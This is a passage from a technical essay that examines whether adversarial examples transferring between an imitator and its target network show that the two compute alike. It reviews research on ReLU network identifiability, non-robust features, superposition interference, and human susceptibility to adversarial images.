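Whether a rotated network computes differently depends partly on the definition. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of change that researchers have proposed ignoring when comparing activations, from reordering the neurons to applying any invertible linear map with a constant shift. Those in favor of ignoring every invertible linear map argue that the next linear layer could undo it. Critics reply that such maps affect training, and that when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, this standard treats all full-rank activations as equivalent. By this lenient standard, the fourth model computes the same way as the version of the target that also stores x₂.

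Other pairs of networks with the same function are harder to call the same. Most of the known examples use ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes ReLU(u) = max(0, u), replacing negative numbers with zero. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give this example:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides return x if it lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise the nearer of those two numbers. The network on the left has two hidden layers of one neuron each, and the one on the right has a single hidden layer of two neurons. At x = 0.3, the neurons on the left output 0.7 and then 0.3, while those on the right output 0.3 and 0. Reordering or rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other, because they have different numbers of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei also give a complete set of rules for converting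 between ReLU networks with the same function on inputs between 0 and 1, apart from some degenerate cases. They borrow the rules from a logic in which statements can be partly true.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much the activations can vary. It begins with linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged and mixes the hidden activations as in the theorem of Gupta and colleagues. Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that fit a given training set as well as possible, and find that they allow nearly arbitrary hidden activations. In one solution, the plotted activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant.

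Braun and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST digits and changed its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. This preserved its answers on the training data but not necessarily its function. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies preserves the function exactly, as does adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. With changes of this kind, they could still make the similarities between the network's activations for different digit images stop reflecting the task.

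Trained networks may have less freedom in their hidden representations than these constructions suggest. Consider a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights 1 and 1 give the same function as 100 and 0.01. But if noise adds 0.01 to w₂, the first network's output rises by 1% and the second's doubles. Braun and colleagues prove that in the linear networks that best withstand noise in their weights, the training data determine the hidden activations up to rotation and reflection. Training that favours small weights may have a similar effect. Noise in the inputs does not, because the expected error it adds depends only on the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁, which is the function itself. So networks with the same function may often have similar representations, but Braun and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how networks learn and warn against assuming it without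 a specific reason.

### What transfer between inputs can rule out

If two models give different answers on even one perturbed input, they have different functions. They must also differ internally, although Klabunde and colleagues point out that the difference could be confined to the final classification layer. In the example, the input (−0.5, 1) shows that neither of the first two imitators has the target's function.

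Successful transfer does not show that two models compute in the same way. The target and the fourth model give the same answer to every input, so no test that compares only answers, including adversarial examples, could tell them apart. Both depend on the same data feature, x₁, but represent it differently. The four-step argument from shared failures to shared computation therefore needs a further reason to think that models with the same function also work in the same way.

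Real imitators do not usually match their target's function as closely as the fourth model does. Any adversarial example that fools an imitator but not its target shows that their functions differ, and transfer rates are usually below 100%. In practice, the question is how much an imperfect match reveals about whether the two compute alike.

### When the function determines the weights

The best objection to all this is that often nobody could have trained the rotated network. A ReLU layer cannot output negative numbers, but rotating its activations usually produces some. Mixing the inputs to the ReLUs instead would change what the layer does. For example, two neurons that receive 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. If the network first replaces these inputs with their sum and difference, 0 and 2, the neurons output 0 and 2, and no fixed linear map can recover the original outputs for all inputs. For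 some ReLU networks, the only changes to the weights that preserve the function are reordering the neurons in a layer and rescaling them. Rescaling a neuron means multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. An imitator with the same architecture and exactly the same function as one of these networks would have to compute the same way.

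The places where a ReLU network's slope changes reveal its weights. The network is linear within regions of the input space, and its slope changes at the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron switches along a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two inputs), whose position gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scale. A neuron in a later layer switches along a line that bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron receives ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 1. Where both coordinates are positive, its boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, with slope −1/2. Where x₁ is negative, the first term disappears and the boundary becomes the horizontal line x₂ = 1/2. The slope of −1/2 shows that the second weight is twice the first, since equal weights would give a slope of −1.

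Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, prove that a ReLU network's function can determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among "general" networks of the same architecture. Almost all networks are general, and the term excludes degenerate cases, such as networks with two neurons that cancel exactly. The theorem covers networks with one output and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, in which no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it. For each such architecture and any bounded open region of inputs (one of limited size that contains some space around each of its points), at least one network has this property, but the theorem does not show that any particular trained classifier does.

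Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, give conditions on the network itself:

- The network is fully connected, so every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer before.
- The function changes slope at every boundary. This can fail if, for instance, a whole layer outputs zero for some inputs, because neurons in earlier layers can then switch on or off with no visible effect.
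- The boundaries of any two connected neurons meet somewhere.

Apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptions, the boundaries of such a network determine its architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, again up to reordering and rescaling. Unlike Phuong and Lampert, Rolnick and Körding do not need to know the architecture in advance. Zhang and Bölcskei's two networks with different depths are not a counterexample, because the neurons of the deeper one switch at x = 1 and x = 0, so their boundaries never meet.

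It is less clear how many real networks qualify. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) defines a "hidden symmetry" as any change to the weights, other than reordering or rescaling, that preserves the function. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active at the same time, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting any output. In every architecture with a hidden layer, a nonzero share of the possible weight settings has hidden symmetries. In experiments on randomly initialized networks, Grigsby and colleagues found signs that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as the input and layers get wider together.

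Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, have since proved the most general existence result. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is an open set of weights that the function determines. The comparison now covers all networks of the same architecture, not only the "general" ones. The "most" in the title refers to architectures. They also construct an open set of networks that have hidden symmetries even though no smaller version of the architecture could produce the same function. Removing redundant neurons is therefore not enough to make the weights unique.

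### From the whole function to a set of tests

These theorems assume that somebody knows the exact function throughout a region, which means knowing its value at infinitely many inputs. A transfer test provides a finite number of answers, and networks can differ between the tested inputs. Suppose an evaluator compares two networks at x = 0 and x = 1, and that one of them has this extra term in its output:

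ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

The term is zero everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it forms a tent 0.1 high. Both tests miss it. More tests would leave narrower gaps, but if the evaluator doesn't know how many neurons the second network has, one of those gaps could always contain a tent.

Knowing the architecture limits such possibilities, and the outputs on a finite set of inputs can then constrain the weights. According to *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021), a well-chosen finite set can determine the weights locally, so that no other network with nearly the same weights would give the same outputs. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) provides conditions that a researcher can check for a given sample. But there is no reason to expect an imitator trained from scratch to start near the target's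 weights, so ruling out nearby networks does not help much. The conditions in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) rule out distant networks as well, but they require inputs that fill a region with some volume, which a finite sample cannot do.

Rolnick and Körding did recover weights from a finite number of queries. Their algorithm searches along lines through the input space for points where the slope of the network's output changes, uses these points to work out the boundaries, and follows them to where they meet. It recovered the first layer of small networks, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. This works because the algorithm receives precise numerical outputs, chooses each query based on earlier answers, and can assume the target is the right kind of network. Adding noise to the outputs makes it fail, and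 it does not apply to networks with pooling layers, which many image classifiers use to combine neighbouring activations.

A transfer test collects much less information. Its inputs lie close to ordinary images, and the attacker chooses them to cause errors, not to locate folds. The evaluator usually records only the winning class, and even recording it for every possible input would not determine a network's numerical outputs or weights. Suppose two networks classify by the sign of a score, which is s(x) in one and s(x) + ReLU(s(x)) in the other. The second score is twice the first when s(x) is positive and equal to it otherwise, so the networks always choose the same class, although their numerical outputs and weights differ.

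The theorems also require the two functions to be identical, and an imitator's function is at best close to its target's. Phuong and Lampert treat whether similar functions have similar weights as a separate problem. For a family of models that includes many language models, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can assign very similar probabilities to their outputs and still have dissimilar representations. They observed the same thing in models trained on CIFAR-10. They also define a different measure of distance between output probabilities, for which a small distance does imply similar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer together by this measure and had more similar representations. Outputs can therefore support conclusions about a model's internals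 when the full probabilities are compared with a suitable measure, but a transfer rate only counts wrong labels.

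## Features as patterns in the data

Networks that share no weights, and were never trained on each other's answers, still fail on many of the same adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this to the data. They argue that image collections contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the right label, in new images as well as in the training set. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor visible features, such as a dog's ears, over these patterns. A tiny perturbation can reverse some of the patterns, and a classifier that relies on them then gives a wrong answer. Because the patterns are in the data, two classifiers trained on similar images will probably both rely on them, and the same perturbation will fool both.

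### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns a number. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each input:

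E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 and 0.1 in class +1 and −1 and −0.1 in class −1. The features f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 10x₂ both equal the label y on every input, so both are perfectly useful, with ρ = 1. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.5, y · f₁ can fall from 1 to 0.5 at worst, so f₁ is robust. But y · f₂ can fall to −4, where f₂ has the sign of the wrong class.

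These definitions do not mention neurons, layers or weights. Under them, a neuron's activation is a feature because it depends on the input, and so is a count of vertical edges computed by hand-written code. When Ilyas and colleagues propose that two models learn similar features, they mean that the models' answers depend on similar patterns in the input. The models may compute those patterns differently. For example, the small network's answer depended only on x₁, but its hidden units held x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

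A simple case shows why separate learners might settle on the same fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite averages and the same spread. If the input numbers vary independently, the most accurate classifier multiplies each number by its average in class +1 divided by its variance, then predicts the class from the sign of the total. If the averages are 1 and 0.1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05, the weights are 1 and 40. The second weight is larger because the second number varies so little. A typical member of class +1 scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the first number by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the second by 0.2 reduces it to −3, which changes the predicted class. The weights depend only on the data, so anyone who fits this kind of classifier to enough examples ends up with the same weak point.

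### Learning from the wrong labels

Real images are too complicated for anyone to list their features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a class t and perturbed the image so that the network would classify it as t.
3. They relabelled the altered image as t.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

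Each perturbation could have a length of at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of a cat might therefore still look like the same cat but carry the label "dog". If the perturbations had worked only because of a quirk of the first network, training on the altered images should not have helped the new network classify ordinary photographs.

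In one version of the experiment they picked t at random, and in another they always used the next class in the list. They repeated both on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals. The new networks gave the correct answer on the following shares of unaltered test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
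| Altered images, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are harder to judge because the groups are very unequal, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 original classes.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) investigates a loophole in the random version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature at first averages 0 among both the images labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog". After the attack, it averages 0.1 in the first group and −0.1 in the second. A network could learn this slight correlation between an ordinary, visible feature and the labels, and use it to classify clean images. Goh attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such leakage.

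The next-class version rules out that explanation. If every cat carries the label "dog", the feature is still at least 0.9 for images with that label, so a network that relied on it would label clean cats as dogs. The score of 43.7% on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something else. Ilyas and colleagues also found that this network gave the next class for 16.2% of clean images, as it would if it had learned from what people can see. They then repeated the experiment, making the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile patterns. A network trained on the resulting images gave the correct class for only 5.8% of clean images and the next class for 65.5%.

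Another researcher, Eric Wallace, suggested that the experiment was a form of distillation. The new labels are the first network's answers to the altered images, so the new network is an imitator. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They argue that the new network has copied the first one's reliance on certain features, as they had proposed. It cannot have copied the weights, they argue, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They compare this to a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new model trained on those labels will also learn to associate green with frogs.

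This exchange matters for the argument from transfer because it suggests how an imitator could acquire its target's weaknesses from labels alone. The labels indicate which patterns the target responds to, and the imitator can learn to respond to the same patterns without having to compute its responses the same way.

To connect these patterns to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. They also trained ordinary classifiers with the same architectures and measured how often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled these classifiers. The transferred attacks succeeded more often on the architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images. This also held for targeted attacks, which they counted as successful only when the second network gave the chosen class. But five architectures are few, and a general resemblance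 to ResNet-50 could have increased both how much an architecture learned from the images and how often it was fooled. The experiment supports a link between learning the same patterns and sharing adversarial examples, but does not isolate the patterns as the cause.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Not every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that do not. He reasoned that an ordinary attack that makes a dog look like a plane to a network may also make the picture a little bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such real clues, he trained ten more networks for the same task and searched for perturbations that would fool the target network but none of the others. With f as the target network, fᵢ as the others, y as the true class and t as the chosen wrong class, the attack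 minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term rewards a perturbation for making the target network answer t, and the second for leaving the other networks' answers correct. Nakkiran then tested the results on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search. He counted a transfer only if this network also answered t, which is same-mistake transfer. He also repeated the next-class experiment with his own perturbations:

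| Attack | Fools the target network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy on clean images after next-class training | Next class given for clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

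Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they were made on almost every time, but they don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about clean images. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that useful patterns explain all adversarial examples, and that the new result fits the trend across their five architectures, since the perturbations that carry no useful pattern are the ones that fail to transfer. This reply is fair, and Nakkiran's experiment supports their explanation of transfer more than it weakens it.

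Nakkiran's figures for the standard attacks give Engstrom and colleagues less support. They cite the 43.7% and 16.2% in their own experiment as evidence that the new network preferred the fragile patterns to the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with a limit on the change to each pixel, the network preferred the visible patterns, giving the correct answer 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4%. Since 23.7% is still well above the 10% expected by chance, the network had learned something real, but how much it relies on the fragile patterns evidently depends on the attack.

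Nakkiran also gives an example in which a weakness comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 until it fit 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. The network then changed its answer on almost any test image when the pixels changed by just 0.01. It had still been robust after one pass through the training data.

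His more fundamental objection is that, by the definition of a non-robust feature, every dataset has them, so saying that a dataset has them explains nothing. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same value on all natural images and differs only away from them. Chen and Liu's classifier, which reverses its answer at a certain distance from the natural images, is an example. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a related problem. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one can produce a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that such combinations cannot explain their results, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label. A network trained on those labels would then fail on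 clean images.

The objection still limits what the data alone can explain. Many functions fit the same images, so two networks will share a fragile one only if training tends to lead both of them to it. Engstrom and colleagues allow that some useful patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures. Transfer therefore depends on both the data and what the two networks tend to learn from them, and having these in common is still much less than computing in the same way.

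Later critics have questioned whether these patterns are real features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the patterns would explain transfer, because they carry predictive information that is reliably present in real images, but calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It denies that they are real features. Even if that is right, two classifiers trained on the same labels could share these patterns, because a pattern only has to help with that task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on how networks store features internally.

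### An attack made from averages

If patterns in the data can cause transfer, it should be possible to make an attack that works on several models without consulting any of them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had already done this with handwritten 3s and 7s. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, took the difference between the two averages, and shifted each digit in the direction of the other class. No model's gradient or answers went into the perturbation. They then tested it on four types of model:

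| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift had a length of 4, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large change, and some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still easily tell which is which. Tramèr and colleagues also tried the method on classifiers that label software as malicious or harmless. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no properties on average reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

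They also prove a theorem about when such a shift must fool a model. Like Gupta and colleagues, they split the model into internal values φ(x) and final weights w, so that f(x) = w · φ(x) + b. Let Δ measure how closely w lines up with the difference between the two classes' average internal values, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. Shifting the input also moves the internal values. The movement has a part α along the difference between those averages and a part β at right angles to it. If Δ is much larger than the model's error rate, and

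E[ −yα ] ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · E[ |β| ]

then the shift fools the model on at least some inputs. When Δ is 0.5, for instance, the average movement towards the wrong class has to exceed the average sideways movement by at least 1.

The theorem guarantees only that the shift fools a model on a share of inputs above zero. That is a weak conclusion, but it applies to each model separately. The same shift therefore works against any two models that meet the conditions, even if their internal values don't resemble each other in any other way. The linear model, the quadratic model and the fully connected network all met the conditions. The convolutional network did not, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

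Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task on which transfer fails. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model on the original 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two pixels in the middle of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model cannot and must still use the digit's shape. After retraining, an ordinary attack fooled the linear model and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack transferred. Both models were still vulnerable and had learned from the same images, so shared training data do not guarantee transfer, and the models must also rely on the same patterns in those data.

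High transfer rates do not require the two models to agree closely. Tramèr and colleagues moved images of digits in the direction of an attack on one network and measured the distance to its decision boundary, where its answer changed. The average distance was 1.64, and a second network's boundary lay only 0.32 from the first one's in the same direction. Even when the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63. The attack could move an image by up to 5, so it could pass the first boundary by far more than the gap to the second.

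### Hand-designed edge features

So far the evidence has come mostly from models that learn their own features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked classifiers whose features were designed by hand. These used a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides an image into small cells, measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of several directions, and adjusts for contrast. Four standard classifiers and a small neural network learned to recognise CIFAR-10 images from these measurements.

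Hsain and colleagues made adversarial examples on VGG16, a convolutional network, and tested them on the HOG classifiers. When each pixel could change by at most 4/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another convolutional network, by 14.4%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to adversarial examples is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

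The figures are weaker than they look, because Hsain and colleagues measured the drops on the same images that they had used to train the classifiers. Before the main experiment, they had also estimated each classifier's accuracy on images held out of training. For one of the HOG settings, the results of the one-step attack were:

| Classifier | Held-out clean images | Clean training images | Attacked training images |
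|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The nearest-neighbours classifier labels each image by a vote among the three stored examples most like it. A training image is itself a stored example, so it gets a vote for its own correct label. A perturbation in any direction can remove that vote if it moves the image away from its stored copy. Even after the attack, this classifier did better on the altered training images than on unaltered images it had never seen. Much of its drop in accuracy, and of the kernel machine's, may therefore be a loss of memorised answers. The linear machine's drop is more convincing, because that machine was about equally accurate on training and held-out images and still lost about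 a third of its accuracy.

Even that drop need not come from a pattern shared with VGG16. Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so they cannot say how much any small change to every pixel would have damaged the edge measurements. One result hints that the damage would have been large. The iterated attack cut VGG16's accuracy to about 1%, compared with about 18% for the one-step attack, yet the one-step attack did more harm to the four standard classifiers in all 32 comparisons. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the iterated attack exploits details specific to VGG16, while the one-step attack disturbs edges more directly. But the one-step attack also changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, so the larger drop may partly reflect a larger disturbance. They also did not report whether the HOG classifiers made the same mistakes as VGG16, so the experiment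 is consistent with shared patterns but is weak evidence for them.

### Adversarial examples for people

A better-controlled test used people as the second model. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed altered photographs to 38 people and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made the perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs an image roughly as the eye does, and kept only those that fooled all ten. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 255, which is visible but leaves the animal recognisable. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns to stop people processing it further.

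As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two other networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, as were 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. The flipped perturbations should have caused about as many errors as the originals if the originals had only made the photographs harder to see.

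In a further test, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. This is harder to explain by poor visibility, which would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a brief-exposure experiment with the same numbers of participants, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. By contrast, the attacks in the study by Elsayed and colleagues succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on the two networks not used to make them. Veerabadran and colleagues also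 tested people on pictures of cats and dogs without a time limit. People still made more errors with the original perturbations (13.5% against 8.9%), which the researchers take as a sign that the perturbations may partly hide the parts of a picture that distinguish the two animals.

They therefore designed experiments in which hiding part of the picture would be less likely to matter. Each participant looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, with 389 participants, neither version belonged to that class. One was perturbed towards it and the other towards a different wrong class. People favoured the version the networks would also have chosen by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Across these experiments, the maximum change per pixel ranged from 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the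 bias grew with the size of the change.

Earlier evidence that people agree with networks was weaker. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported that people could guess which labels networks had given to adversarial images, most of which were meaningless patterns rather than altered photographs. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. In a new experiment with four possible answers, where chance was 25%, agreement was 49.8% when the wrong answers were random, but 28.5% when all four answers shared obvious features with the image, such as a glowing orange curve. People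 seemed to be making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants compared two versions of the same photograph.

Brains and networks may respond to the same perturbations because they process images in similar ways. Elsayed and colleagues used short exposures partly because these are thought to limit feedback in the brain, which would make its processing more like the networks'. But the effect also appears when people have unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues think it more likely comes from statistical patterns in natural images, to which both people and networks are sensitive, than from the detailed architecture of the networks. If so, some transfer can occur between systems with very different internal mechanisms. However, the effect on people is only a few percentage points, so it does not show that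 such patterns explain the much higher transfer rates between networks.

### What an imitator can get from the data

An imitator usually learns from the same kind of images as its target, so both can find the same useful but fragile patterns. The attack made from class averages shows that one such pattern can fool several kinds of model. The third step of the argument from transfer is that shared failures are unlikely unless both models use the same features. That may be true if features are patterns in the data, but then the fourth step, from shared features to shared computation, does not follow. A linear model and a neural network can both respond to the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, although the linear model has no hidden layers in which to represent it.

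An imitator also learns from the target's answers. In the next-class experiment, a new network trained on the original's answers came to rely on some of the same patterns, even when the two had different architectures. The target's labels could therefore lead an imitator to learn fragile patterns that an independent model would not. Even if adversarial examples transfer better to the imitator than to an independent model, the difference could come from copied data patterns rather than copied computation.

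## Features as directions inside the network

Shared patterns in the data can give two networks the same weakness without making them compute in the same way. A second explanation of transfer uses "feature" in the other sense, to mean a direction in a network's activations, such as one that represents fur. On this account, the angles between these directions determine which perturbations fool a network, and two networks fail on the same inputs because their directions are arranged similarly.

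### Superposition and interference

A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but far more than 500 properties of an image may bear on its class. The network can still represent them all if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and is present in an image with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To measure feature j, the next layer can take the part of h that lies along vⱼ:

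vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over every other feature i

The first term is the correct reading and the rest is interference. If two directions overlap by 0.3, one feature at full strength adds 0.3 to the reading for the other. Most features are absent from any one image, so the interference usually stays small. But an attacker can add faint traces of many features at once, chosen so that their interference adds up.

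Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that interference between overlapping features is one cause of adversarial examples and of their transfer. They point out that overlap is often unavoidable in a network's last layer. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

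### A network small enough to analyse

To test the idea, Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could work out the true class of any input, even after an attack. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, with one block of numbers per class. The true class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W_e to get hidden activations, then multiplies these by a matrix W_d to get a score for each class. It has fewer hidden activations than classes, so the classes must share dimensions. The trained networks were still more than 95% accurate.

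Suppose an attacker wants the network to answer b when the true class is a. Let w_a and w_b be the rows of W_d that produce the two scores. A perturbation δ moves the hidden activations by W_eδ, which changes the gap between the scores by (w_b − w_a) · W_eδ. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that changes the gap most points along

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

In the trained networks, an input for class c moves the hidden activations in nearly the same direction as w_c. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for every class, even those unrelated to a or b, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with w_b − w_a.

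An invented network with four classes and two hidden activations shows how this works. Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions along the first axis, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the second. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) belongs to class 1, and the network classifies it correctly, because class 1 scores 0.5 and class 2 scores 0.4. The formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1) as the direction that pushes the answer towards class 2. Moving each input value by 0.03 in that direction produces (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but it now scores 0.44 and class 2 scores 0.46, so the network wrongly picks class 2.

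In a second network, class 1 is opposite class 4, and class 2 is opposite class 3. The attack leaves the scores for the first two classes, x₁ − x₄ and x₂ − x₃, at 0.5 and 0.4, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The interference that helped the attacker in the first network cancels out in this one.

Rotating all the directions together makes no such difference. If Q is a rotation, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and the best attack on the rotated network is

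(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

This is the same as before, so only the angles between the directions matter.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, to compare this formula with the perturbations that an iterated attack found. The average was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When they gave each class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They also kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

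### Making the networks more alike

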